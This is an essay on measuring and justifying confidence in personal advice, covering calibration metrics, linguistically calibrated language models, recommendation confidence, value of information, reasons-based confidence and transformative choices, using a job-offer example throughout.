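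CDL is also hard to estimate. If a forecaster says 61.2% once, 58.7% once and never repeats a number, each forecast can be compared with only one outcome. In hindsight, the best correction to each is either 0% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to have misled people. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that for calibrated forecasts spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds, the apparent loss is at least 1/9 however many forecasts are collected, although the true loss is zero.

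Work from 2025 avoids this problem by restricting which corrections count. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) checks calibration over intervals of forecasts, such as all those between 50% and 70%. The resulting measure can be estimated from data and still limits the harm to decisions. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that this approach is feasible if corrections can never move a higher forecast below a lower one, but impossible if any gradual adjustment is allowed.

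Bairaktari and colleagues object that the choice of permitted corrections is arbitrary, and instead change how people use the forecasts. If everyone rounds a forecast before acting on it, the same numbers recur and an examiner can check them. For a simple version of this method, the best number of steps is roughly the cube root of the number of forecasts, so an examiner who has followed up 1,000 clients could check forecasts in steps of about ten percentage points. Bairaktari and colleagues' own measure makes better use of the data, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers another that is testable and useful for decisions, but none of this work would justify an adviser in giving a figure as precise as 61.7%.

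### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Advice usually comes as several paragraphs, with phrases like "probably" and "I'd be surprised if" instead of a single number. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration for such texts through their readers. A reader sees the text, later meets a related question, and gives a probability for each possible answer. The model that wrote the text is linguistically calibrated if the reader's probabilities are calibrated. Under this definition, nobody has to decide what "probably" means in general. The result also depends on the reader, so the same text could lead to calibrated probabilities for doctors but not for patients.

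Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. The model first learnt to write paragraphs with confidence statements, based on how often the same claim appeared across many of its own drafts. It was then rewarded according to the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer after reading its paragraph. The comparison model was rewarded for stating correct answers and expressed no doubt.

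| Question set | Accuracy, comparison model | Accuracy, calibrated model | Readers' ECE, comparison model | Readers' ECE, calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |

These results are for simulated readers, and human readers gave similar ones on TriviaQA. The comparison model's accuracy and its readers' ECE add up to 1 in every row, so readers treated its answers as practically certain. Part of the improvement therefore comes simply from expressing doubt. The first stage alone reduced the readers' ECE on TriviaQA to 0.166.

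All of these questions had known answers, and in a further test on biographies, Band and colleagues removed subjective claims before scoring. Their definition could still apply to the factual part of personal advice. People could read an adviser's reply and estimate the chance that the new job lasts two years, and an examiner could score those estimates. But Band and colleagues also assume that the text doesn't influence the answer. That is true of a patient's diagnosis, but an adviser's reply can affect whether someone succeeds in a new job.

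### Putting a number on a recommendation

Recommendation confidence is the probability, given what the adviser doesn't know about the person's value weights and the chances of each outcome, that one option has the higher expected utility. In the job example:

recommendation confidence = P(1 + 5p + 3w > 7 − 3w)

If the adviser is sure that p is 0.6, the new job is worth 4 + 3w and staying is worth 7 − 3w, so taking the job is better whenever w exceeds 0.5.

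The adviser can learn about w without asking for a number. Say the person prefers a job rated 8 for fulfilment and 4 for security to one rated 5 and 6. Under the weighted average, w must then be at least 0.4. If they also prefer a job rated 5 and 9 to one rated 6 and 5, w is at most 0.8. If w is equally likely to lie anywhere between those limits, three-quarters of the range is above 0.5, so recommendation confidence is 75%.

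Decision analysts have used this number for years. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023) call it the pairwise winning index in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*. To calculate it, analysts draw many sets of weights that fit the person's stated preferences and count how often one option beats the other. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) describes a version that also allows for uncertainty about the options.

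The 75% and the 60% are probabilities of different things. The new job has a 60% chance of working out, and everyone in this range of weights will be worse off for moving if it fails, so the move also has a 60% chance of turning out better than staying. The 75% is the probability that the move is the better bet for this person, given a 60% chance of success. A client for whom the move was the better bet can still lose the job, and this wouldn't count against the adviser's 75%.

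Uncertainty about the chance itself does affect recommendation confidence. Suppose the adviser thinks p is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, depending on whether the employer has secure funding. The average is still 60%. At 40%, the move is better for only a third of the possible weights, and at 80% it is better for all of them, so recommendation confidence falls to 67%.

High recommendation confidence in an option doesn't always mean that the adviser should recommend it. Suppose that p is 60% again and the adviser thinks there is a 75% chance that w is 0.6 and a 25% chance that it is 0.1. Taking the job then has a 75% chance of being better by 0.6 points and a 25% chance of being worse by 2.4 points, so staying is better by 0.15 points on average. An adviser who always recommends the option more likely to be better would give the wrong advice here.

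An examiner can sometimes measure w, unlike the counterfactual outcome. The examiner could take the clients for whom an adviser reported 75%, question them carefully about their priorities, and count how many have a w above 0.5. Clinical researchers make a similar measurement when they assess the agreement between values and choices. This would test the adviser's beliefs about people's values, but not the forecast or the ratings, and only if those people have settled values to report.

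### What another question is worth

An adviser who is 75% sure could recommend the job now or ask about the person's priorities first. With w spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, the average weight is 0.6. Taking the job is worth 5.8 on average and staying is worth 5.2, so without further information the adviser should recommend the job. That recommendation is wrong if w is below 0.5, which has a 25% chance. When it is wrong, the person loses between 0 and 0.6 points, or 0.3 on average. Learning w exactly is therefore worth 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 points. Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is the average value of the best choice after learning the answer minus the value of the best choice now. If answering takes time and effort worth more than 0.075 points to the person, the adviser shouldn't ask.

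The adviser doesn't need to know the exact weight. Asking only whether security matters more than fulfilment is also worth 0.075 points, because nothing else about w affects the choice. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the general point that an adviser can usually find the best decision without fully knowing someone's preferences.

An adviser can also use value of information to decide what to ask about. If the job's chance of working out is either 40% or 80%, learning the true figure is worth 0.2 points, because at 40% the average client should stay. Finding out about the employer's funding is then more than twice as useful as asking about the client's priorities.

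An answer is worth nothing if it wouldn't change the choice. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states a version of this for AI assistants, which is that an answer can't have positive information value if it changes neither beliefs nor the value of any action. An answer that does change beliefs may still be worth nothing. Suppose people misreport which value matters more to them one time in ten, whatever their true weight. Among those who say "security", the losses from wrongly staying equal the gains from rightly staying, so the question is worth nothing. Mistakes seem likely to come mostly from people whose weight is close to 0.5, in which case they would do less harm.

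Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a procedure on this principle. It starts with a probability distribution over the person's values, which the adviser might learn from a population of similar people. At each step it picks a question by its value of information, and it stops when the expected loss from recommending the option that currently looks best falls below a set limit. In the job example that loss is 0.075 points, so with a limit of 0.1 the adviser would recommend the job without asking anything.

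Many AI systems instead ask questions until their confidence passes a fixed threshold, which doesn't account for what is at stake. In the case where w is either 0.6 or 0.1, recommendation confidence is also 75%, but learning w is worth 0.45 points, six times as much as before. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Their method has a language model estimate how likely each possible user intention is, simulate the answers to each possible question, and ask only if the expected gain exceeds the burden of asking. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one condition that mixed animal guessing with diagnosis, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

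Each task had a hidden right answer and a fixed number of points for finding it, such as 1 for the animal and 10 for the disease. In personal advice, the adviser would have to estimate the points too. The method also relies on the model's guesses about what the user wants, and it will stop too early if those guesses are overconfident. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tries to teach assistants when to ask by training them on requests with some information removed, so that what a good question would have revealed is known during training. That works for a missing detail, but it's less clear that it works for a priority the person has never thought about.

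Asking the user a question can easily do more harm than good. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user with n preferences. The assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest, getting B wrong. The user's utility is n − k − B, so each question lowers it as much as one wrong guess does. If the preferences are yes-or-no and unrelated, even blind guessing is wrong only half the time, so no question is worth asking. In this model, questions raise utility only when one answer helps the assistant guess several other preferences.

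### Recommend, state a condition, or ask

An adviser can also make the recommendation conditional: "If security matters more to you, stay. Otherwise, take the job." The person can then apply their own priorities without having to tell the adviser what they are.

| Policy | Average value if the person judges their priorities correctly | Average value if they are wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|
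| Recommend the job | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| State the condition | 5.875 | 5.725 |
| Ask, then recommend | 5.875 minus the cost of asking | 5.8 minus the cost of asking |

A conditional recommendation works best when people know their own priorities, because it gets the full benefit of that information without the adviser having to ask. It also suits leaflets and articles, where the writer can't question each reader. But it does worse than recommending the job unconditionally if people often misjudge whether they meet the condition. An adviser who asks can give an unreliable answer less weight, whereas a reader applying the condition alone will probably just act on their own answer.

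The condition must also be correct. "If security matters more" is right only because the chance of success is 60%. At 50%, the threshold for w rises to 0.58, and a person should move only if fulfilment matters to them at least 1.4 times as much as security. Because the threshold depends on the forecast, a conditional recommendation can still be well or badly calibrated. "Matters more" is also vague unless the person knows that it compares one point on the adviser's fulfilment scale with one point on the security scale. "Stay if you would give up some fulfilment to gain the same amount of security" would be plainer.

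With five or six relevant values, the conditions become too long to follow, and it makes more sense to ask the one or two questions that could change the result. Sometimes the adviser needs neither. If the person's answers had already placed w between 0.55 and 0.8, for example, taking the job would be better throughout that range. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) likewise argues that language models can be justified in acting on preferences that are only partly specified.

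An unconditional "take the job" is reasonable when little is at stake or when nearly everyone's values favor the same choice. Otherwise, at 75% recommendation confidence, it is the wrong advice for one client in four, and those clients have no way to tell. Stating the condition adds only one sentence, and those clients can then notice that the advice doesn't fit them.

### Are the numbers invented?

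The adviser made up the ratings, such as the 9 for fulfilment, as well as the range of weights and the assumption that every weight in the range is equally likely, so the 75% may look much more exact than it is. Decision analysts share part of this concern. *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method* (2020), which compares new uses for a historic building, calls a recommendation based on a single set of weights "meaningless and arbitrary to some extent". The usual response is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions and checking whether the recommendation stays the same.

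In the table below, w stays between 0.4 and 0.8, but the weights the adviser considers most likely vary. In the last three rows, the probability falls linearly from the most likely weight.

| Adviser's belief about w | Recommendation | Recommendation confidence | Value of learning w |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | Take | 75% | 0.075 |
| Most likely 0.6 | Take | 88% | 0.025 |
| Most likely 0.4 | Take | 56% | 0.138 |
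| Most likely 0.8 | Take | 94% | 0.013 |

The recommendation is the same in every row, but the confidence ranges from 56% to 94%, so the objection applies to the 75% figure but not to the advice to take the job. Lowering the new job's fulfilment rating from 9 to 8 for the case where it works out also reduces the confidence, from 75% to 61%. Few people could say which of those ratings is right for a job they haven't started.

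The adviser can avoid choosing a distribution over the weights. One way is to report whether an option is better for all the weights that fit the person's stated preferences, or only for some of them. Arcidiacono and colleagues call these necessary and possible preference. In the job example, taking the job and staying are both possibly preferred and neither is necessarily preferred, which gives the person little help in choosing. Another way is to limit the worst mistake, as Wang and Boutilier do in their work on choosing questions for automated decision aids. Taking the job is at most 0.6 points worse than staying, when w is 0.4, while staying can be 1.8 points worse than taking the job, when w is 0.8. An adviser who wants to keep the largest possible loss small would recommend the job, without having to judge which weights are likely.

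Sensitivity analysis can also find the comparisons that depend on arbitrary choices. In an example from *Representation of preferences for multiple criteria decision aiding* (2024), a dean compares students on several criteria and checks the results with 100,000 random sets of weights. The overall relation changes for only one pair of students, so the dean can trust the other comparisons more and look again at that pair. An adviser could similarly report a range, such as "somewhere between 55% and 95%, depending on how you see your priorities", and say which assumption changes it most.

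But varying the numbers in a model can't reveal what the model leaves out. The calculation includes only two values, fulfilment and security, and assumes that w stays the same after the move, although a new job can change what a person cares about. Suppose the person also cares about time at home, and would rate staying 8 and the new job 3 on it. For someone with the average weight of 0.6 on fulfilment relative to security, giving time at home 11% of the total weight would be enough to reverse the recommendation, and an adviser who hadn't thought of it wouldn't discover this by trying every w from 0.4 to 0.8.

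## Theory: confidence as the strength and stability of reasons

Two advisers may both be 75% confident in a recommendation even though one has read only a single message and the other has asked questions for an hour. Reasons-based confidence is meant to capture this difference in how much they know, because it also depends on how easily a new reason could overturn the recommendation.

### Balance and weight

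The economist John Maynard Keynes drew the underlying distinction, between the balance of evidence and its weight, in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The balance is how the favourable evidence compares with the unfavourable, and it determines the probability. The weight is how much relevant knowledge there is compared with relevant ignorance. New evidence can move the probability up or down, but for Keynes it always adds weight. He kept the distinction in his later economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) describes a footnote from that later work explaining that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable".

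In the job example, where the new job has a 60% chance of working out, taking it is better if w, the person's weight on fulfilment, is above 0.5. Suppose two advisers start by treating every value of w from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and that each remark the person makes favours fulfilment with probability w and security otherwise. After s remarks for fulfilment and f for security, the probability of each w is proportional to w<sup>s</sup>(1 − w)<sup>f</sup>.

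The first adviser reads one message, which favours fulfilment, so the probability that w is above 0.5 is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. The second adviser hears 19 remarks in a long conversation, 11 for fulfilment and 8 for security. The same method also gives 75%.

| | One message | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation confidence now | 75% | 75% |
| After one more remark for fulfilment | 88% | 81% |
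| After one more remark for security | 50% | 67% |
| Further remarks for security needed to reach 50% | 1 | 3 |
| Value of learning w exactly | 0.25 points | 0.10 points |

The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), argues that weight shows up mainly as this kind of stability. When evidence is too vague to support any particular number, Joyce represents it with a set of probabilities. If an adviser knows only that someone "has been thinking about work", insisting on exactly 50% seems odd.

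Sets of probabilities also have a problem, called inertia, which *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* traces to Roger White and Aron Vallinder. Suppose an adviser tries to be completely open-minded by including every possible starting opinion about w. Some of those opinions are so firm that 19 remarks barely move them, so the adviser's range still runs from almost 0% to almost 100% after the long conversation. To learn anything, the adviser has to rule out some starting opinions before having evidence against them.

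Keynes was unsure how important weight is. In the table, it matters because the advisers can still ask questions, and asking is more useful to the one who has read only one message. If the offer expires tonight and nobody can learn anything more, both advisers should recommend the job under standard decision theory.

### How much confidence a decision needs

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, the decision theorist Brian Hill (2019) argues that weight should affect the choice itself. In one of his examples, a doctor believes that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for one patient, while for the other the evidence is contradictory and two-thirds is a best guess. Under standard theory, the doctor must make the same recommendation for both. Hill finds it reasonable to be more cautious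 with the second patient, and proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs to play a role in the decision.

Hill replaces the single probability with a series of sets of probabilities, each containing the one before. A small set represents what the adviser believes with little confidence, and a large set what the adviser is nearly sure of. The stakes determine which set to use. Suppose w is known to be 0.6, so staying is worth 5.2.

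| Stakes | Chances of working out that the adviser considers | Value of the new job | Better than staying throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% only | 5.8 | Yes |
| Medium | 50% to 70% | 5.3 to 6.3 | Yes |
| High | 40% to 80% | 4.8 to 6.8 | No |

Someone who could return to their old job might use the first row, and someone who would have to sell their home might use the last. Hill's framework does not specify what to do when the options overlap. One rule is to choose the option with the better worst case, which here is staying. Another is to choose an option only if it is better for every probability in the set, and in the last row neither option is.

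Hill treats how much confidence to demand at given stakes as a matter of the decision-maker's own attitude, much like their values. So an adviser could say, "I'm fairly confident that the chance is at least 50%, and very confident that it's at least 40%," and let the person decide which figure to rely on. The UN's climate panel already reports in this form. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill (2025) cites its estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel has high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C.

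People can also be more or less sure of their own values. Hill (2012), in *Confidence in preferences*, describes someone who is confident about sacrificing one life to save a hundred, less confident about sacrificing one to save five, and quite unsure whether to sacrifice a gifted musician for a talented economist. He represents this confidence with nested sets of rankings instead of probabilities. Under his theory, people should defer a decision if its importance requires more confidence than they have in the relevant preferences. That is sensible advice for someone considering a career change with no deadline. It helps less with a job offer that expires on Friday, because deferring the decision means letting the offer lapse and staying in the current job.

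Two advisers may also be confident about different things. A recruiter may know whether the new employer is sound, while the person's sister knows how much they worry about money. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill, 2026) develops a rule for combining opinions under which someone can count as an expert on one question but not on another.

### From reasons to a recommendation

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, give a formal account of how a list of reasons turns into a preference, which neither Keynes nor Hill explains. A motivating reason is a statement that can be true or false of each option and that affects the person's preference, such as "the work is fulfilling". To compare two options, the person collects the motivating reasons that are true of each and prefers the option whose collection ranks higher. Dietrich and List call this ranking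 the weighing relation.

In the simplest case, each reason has a numerical weight, and the person adds up the weights for each option. Suppose "fulfilling" counts for 4, "secure" for 3 and "home by six" for 2. The new job is fulfilling, and the old one is secure and gets the person home by six. Someone who thinks only about fulfilment and security prefers the new job, by 4 to 3. Once they also think about evenings at home, they prefer the old one, by 5 to 4. The jobs and the weights stay the same, and the preference changes only because the person considers another reason. Standard decision theory has trouble with this because it takes preferences between fully described outcomes as fixed.

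Dietrich and List prove that one weighing relation can account for all of a person's preferences, whichever reasons are motivating, if and only if two conditions hold:

- The person is indifferent between options when the same motivating reasons are true of both.
- Starting to care about something that is true of neither option doesn't change the preference between them.

If neither job is near the sea, for instance, a new love of the sea shouldn't affect the choice.

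These conditions still allow some strange ways of weighing reasons. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, a buyer chooses among three cars, each of which has exactly two of three properties (fast, big and environmentally friendly). The buyer's preferences among the cars are consistent whichever properties are motivating, yet the buyer ranks speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. The inconsistency would show if there were also cars with only one of the properties. An examiner who wants to know whether a careers adviser weighs reasons consistently should therefore also ask about invented jobs, including one whose only relevant property is that it is fulfilling.

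The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that the theory covers only some of what people call reasons. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but people who carry one usually care about staying dry rather than about rain itself. Likewise, "the employer has two years of funding" is a reason to take a job only because it makes a secure income more likely. This distinction is useful for checking advice, because claims about funding or its effect on job security can be tested against the facts, but only the person can say how much a secure income matters to them.

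### What an informed self would want

Dietrich and List's theory can describe both the preferences people have and those they ought to have, but it doesn't settle which reasons should count. Ideal-adviser theories suggest an answer by defining good advice as whatever the person would want for themselves if they were fully informed and thinking clearly.

The philosopher Peter Railton gave the best-known version in 1986. On his view, something is good for a person if their fully informed self would want the actual, uninformed person to want it. The self has to be informed because people can want things by mistake, like someone who wants to drink from a glass of bleach because they think it's water. Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two can have different needs. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88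 gives the example of a person who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Their informed self already knows, and so has no desire to look it up. On Railton's view, an adviser who is 75% sure about the job would be 75% sure that the person's informed self would want them to take it.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this kind of approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the informed self may need to know what each is like from the inside. But ten years of risky, absorbing work could leave someone unable to appreciate a quiet job as a settled person would. Erasing the memory of each life before the next doesn't clearly help, because all the memories must return before the comparison. Informed selves from different times might also disagree, with no obvious way to choose among them. Sobel also suggests that an informed self,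 accustomed to perfection, might think its ordinary counterpart better off dead.

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a fully informed self may lack authority over the actual person. If full information would change someone greatly, they can reasonably reply that the informed person isn't really them. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The convert thinks the actual person should convert too, but it would be unreasonable for that person to do so just because the convert wants it. Shemmer concludes that the informed self should give only advice that it could, at least in principle, justify to the person or to someone the person has good reason to trust. This limits the informed self's wishes so much that they no longer match the ordinary idea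 of well-being.

The theory seems to be in serious trouble as a definition of what is good for people, but it is easier to defend as a guide for advisers. A definition has to be right in every case, while a method only has to be reasonably accurate, a distinction crazy88 also draws. A careers adviser can ask what this client would probably think after a month in each job without settling what complete information would be. Shemmer's condition even becomes an advantage here, because people can't consult their informed selves and so need recommendations to come with reasons they can examine.

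### Four requirements on stated reasons

An examiner can check those reasons without knowing which option is better. Good reasons-based confidence should meet at least four requirements.

First, the recommendation should follow from the stated reasons. The examiner can test this by giving the reasons and their weights to someone who hasn't seen the recommendation and asking which option the reasons support. Suppose an adviser gives fulfilment a weight of 4 in favour of the new job, and security 3 and evenings at home 2 in favour of staying. If the adviser then recommends the new job, anyone can find the mistake by adding up the weights.

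Second, confidence should fall when a supporting reason is removed. For the adviser who has read one message, removing it should lower confidence from 75% to 50%. In the long conversation, removing one of the 11 remarks for fulfilment should lower confidence only to 68%, while removing a remark for security should raise it to 82%. This requirement can help detect reasons that an adviser invented afterwards. Dietrich and List describe people who defend a choice with respectable reasons that played no part in it. If an adviser cites the client's love of the work but is just as confident when every mention of it is removed, the confidence probably came from some other reason.

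The test is easier to run on an AI system than on a person, because an examiner can delete a sentence and start a new conversation, but a human adviser can't forget what they've been told. Philosophers call a related difficulty the problem of old evidence. Once someone is certain of a fact, learning it again can't raise their confidence, although the fact still supports the conclusion. Hawthorne (2005), in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support*, argues that how strongly someone believes a claim and how strongly evidence supports it are separate quantities, and that support isn't merely what the belief would have been without the evidence. The size of the fall in confidence is therefore a useful but imperfect sign of how much a reason matters. Confidence may hardly move if another reason makes the same point. Reasons can also interact. Paid overtime, for example, counts in favor of a job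 mainly when the hours are long. Dietrich and List note that a reason can be called "for" or "against" an option without qualification only if its weight doesn't depend on the other reasons.

Third, confidence shouldn't change with irrelevant wording. "Should I leave my secure job for a fulfilling one?" and "Should I take a fulfilling job and leave my secure one?" describe the same choice. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) can explain why an adviser might answer the two questions differently, since the context can change which properties stand out, but this doesn't justify the difference.

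It can be hard to tell which wording is irrelevant, though. Dietrich and List (2013) imagine a diner who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, then starts thinking about Bordeaux wine and switches, although neither serves wine. They suggest that the thought of wine also made the diner care about sophisticated food, which only one of the restaurants offers. Similarly, a client who writes "abandon my team" instead of "leave my team" may be revealing a loyalty the adviser should consider. Testing changes made by an examiner, such as reordering the sentences, is safer than comparing how different clients write.

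Fourth, the adviser should name what would change the advice. When w is 0.6, the new job is better only if its chance of working out is above 48%. If the adviser says "I'd tell you to stay if the chance were below about half", an examiner can test this by supplying a chance of 40%, which should change the advice. A minor fact that the adviser never mentioned shouldn't reverse the advice.

The requirements work best together. An adviser who says 75% to everyone correctly ignores irrelevant wording, but also ignores the removal of every reason. Graders with a rubric could judge whether the conclusion follows and whether the adviser has named what would change it, but testing the other two requirements means asking again with the wording changed or reasons removed.

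### Coherent but wrong

An astrologer could meet all four requirements. The recommendation to turn down the job follows from the position of Saturn. The astrologer would be less confident if the client's birth date removed Saturn from the chart, and equally confident however the client phrased the question. The astrologer can also say exactly what would change the advice, such as waiting until March. These reasons are stable and coherent, but they have nothing to do with how the job will go. A forecaster who is wrong about rain finds out the next day, whereas the four requirements include nothing that would correct the astrologer.

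Part of the reply is that incoherence is still worth finding, even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose an adviser gives 75% to one wording of a claim and 40% to another wording of the same claim. At least one number must be wrong as a report of how well the reasons support it. If the claim is either true or false, the adviser would also do better to say 57.5% both times. For two forecasts q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> of the same claim, with average m, the average Brier penalty is

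½[(q<sub>1</sub> − y)² + (q<sub>2</sub> − y)²] = (m − y)² + ((q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>)/2)²

The last term is 0.031 here, and the adviser can avoid it by giving the average, whether the claim turns out to be true (y = 1) or false (y = 0). An examiner can therefore show, without knowing whether the claim is true, that the adviser is losing accuracy. This test catches only inconsistent advisers, so it misses the astrologer, who is consistent.

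The better reply is that reasons can also be checked against evidence. The astrologer relies on the claim that people with such a chart do badly in new jobs, and a researcher can test this by following up people who took new jobs. Any claim about what an option will lead to can be tested the same way, and the client can correct claims about what matters to them. Together with the four requirements, these checks would rule out the astrologer and many advisers who seem more plausible.

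The four requirements wouldn't rule out every bad adviser. Dietrich and List point out that someone can act on the right reasons and still weigh them wrongly. An adviser might get every fact right, mention both fulfilment and security, and wrongly persuade a worried parent that security hardly counts. Asking the parent afterwards may not reveal the mistake, because the parent now agrees. The requirements are therefore much better for showing that an adviser's confidence is unfounded than for showing that it is justified. A high score on them shouldn't replace a forecasting record where one is available.

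### Can a value claim be 70% likely?

An adviser who says "I'm 70% sure that fulfilment matters more than security" may be making a psychological claim about what matters to this client, which can be right or wrong like any other factual claim. The adviser may also mean that fulfilment is more important whatever the client thinks, and philosophers disagree about whether a probability for that claim could be accurate.

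Realists think there are facts about what matters, so a claim about what matters is either true or false. If it is true, a credence (a degree of belief) of 70% is closer to the truth than one of 40%. The Brier penalty is therefore well defined, but nobody can calculate it because no event will show whether the claim is true. Realists can check whether an adviser's credences are consistent and respond sensibly to arguments, but they can't count how many of the adviser's 70% claims turned out true. In Railton's theory, the facts depend on what the client's informed self would want, so there can be some indirect evidence, such as what similar people wanted after trying both kinds of work.

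Some anti-realists are error theorists, who hold that all claims about objective value are false, so the only accurate credence in one is zero. Others are non-cognitivists, who hold that such claims express attitudes instead of describing facts. Dietrich and List's theory has a non-cognitivist reading, on which the weighing relation represents only what the person is disposed to prefer, so there is no fact that could make the 70% accurate.

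Non-cognitivists then have to explain what the 70% means. It can't simply be the strength of a preference, because someone can be certain that a value matters slightly, or unsure whether it matters enormously. The philosopher Michael Smith made this point in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002). Hill's nested rankings are one possible answer, since they represent how sure people are of their preferences while treating the preferences as entirely subjective. This kind of confidence has no truth to match, but it can still be too low for an important decision. It must also be consistent, so someone who is highly confident in preferring A to B and B to C has to be at least as confident in preferring A to C.

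A careers adviser can usually avoid this dispute, because they need to know what the client values, and both sides accept that there are facts about that. The dispute matters when the adviser thinks the client's priorities are mistaken, for example that they should care less about money and more about their children. Even if realists are right, nobody could check 70% confidence in that claim against a record. The adviser would do better to give the reason and say what would count against it, so that the client can judge the argument instead of deferring to a number.

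## Theory: decisions that change or outrun the person's preferences

Confidence in a recommendation can be accurate only if the person's own values determine which option is better, and for some decisions they may not. Becoming a parent may change what a person cares about, two careers may be so different that neither is better, and someone asked about their priorities may work out an answer on the spot.

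### Choices nobody can value in advance

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physics of colour, but until she leaves the room she doesn't know what it is like to see red, or whether she will find it joyful or terrifying. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches something that people can't learn any other way. For many people, having a child is also personally transformative, meaning it changes their core preferences.

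To calculate expected utility, a person needs at least a rough value for each outcome, and Paul thinks a prospective parent has none for being a parent. Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help, since even picking the option with the better worst case requires values for the outcomes. Dividing parenthood into "it's wonderful" and "it's awful" doesn't help either, since the person doesn't know how wonderful or how awful it would be. A prospective parent might guess the right value, but Paul thinks relying on the guess would not be rational.

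Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, replies that the person can treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty and learn about it from other people. In an invented example, 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. A person who knows nothing else can use these shares as probabilities, which gives an average of −0.8. If remaining childless counts as 0, parenthood has a 70% chance of being better for this person but is slightly worse on average, so an adviser could still have reason to advise against it.

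Paul objects that people who decide this way become alienated from their own choice, because they rely on statistics about others. But as Pettigrew points out, they consult the statistics as evidence about their own values, not to defer to what society approves of. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that the shares may be quite different among adoptive parents, say, or among parents with the same family support as the person deciding. Someone who can't rule that out doesn't *know* the probabilities, and Moss thinks that only known probabilities can justify a decision. Pettigrew answers that the same would apply to a doctor whose treatment cured 98% of trial patients, so the problem is the familiar one of choosing a reference class and isn't special to transformative experiences.

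Testimony seems a good enough answer for advisers. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, also argues that people can decide rationally, and disputes Paul and Kieran Healy's description of having a child as "a leap of faith, not a carefully calibrated rational choice". Paul's examples show that people can't know the value of parenthood beforehand, but not that no such value exists.

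An examiner can still score forecasts of events, such as whether both parents will be in work two years later. An adviser can also still state recommendation confidence, but must base it on other parents' reports, and questioning the client beforehand can't confirm it. An adviser who gives reasons should therefore say whose experience the figure comes from and how those people resemble the client.

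### When the choice changes the values

Other people's reports don't determine what someone should do if the choice will change their own preferences. Suppose the person with the job offer now gives fulfilment a weight w of 0.4, which would rise to 0.7 after a year in the new job but remain at 0.4 if they stayed. The new job still has a 60% chance of working out, and the person judges each option as a bet at those odds.

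| When the person judges | w | Value of the new job | Value of staying | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | Stay |
| A year after taking the job | 0.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | Take the job |
| A year after staying | 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | Stay |

Suppose some clients are deciding whether to take a new job or stay in their current one, and a year later each will think the option they chose was better, whichever it was. If one adviser told all their clients to take the job, another told all theirs to stay, and the clients followed the advice, every client in a follow-up survey would say the advice was right. Each adviser could have claimed 100% confidence and looked perfectly calibrated.

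Pettigrew has a starker example of why later approval is a poor test. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, but that is clearly a bad reason not to wait. Regret can mislead too. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the book disappointing and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. In a follow-up survey, Deborah would say the advice she took was right and Cheragh would say hers was wrong, whatever they had been advised to do.

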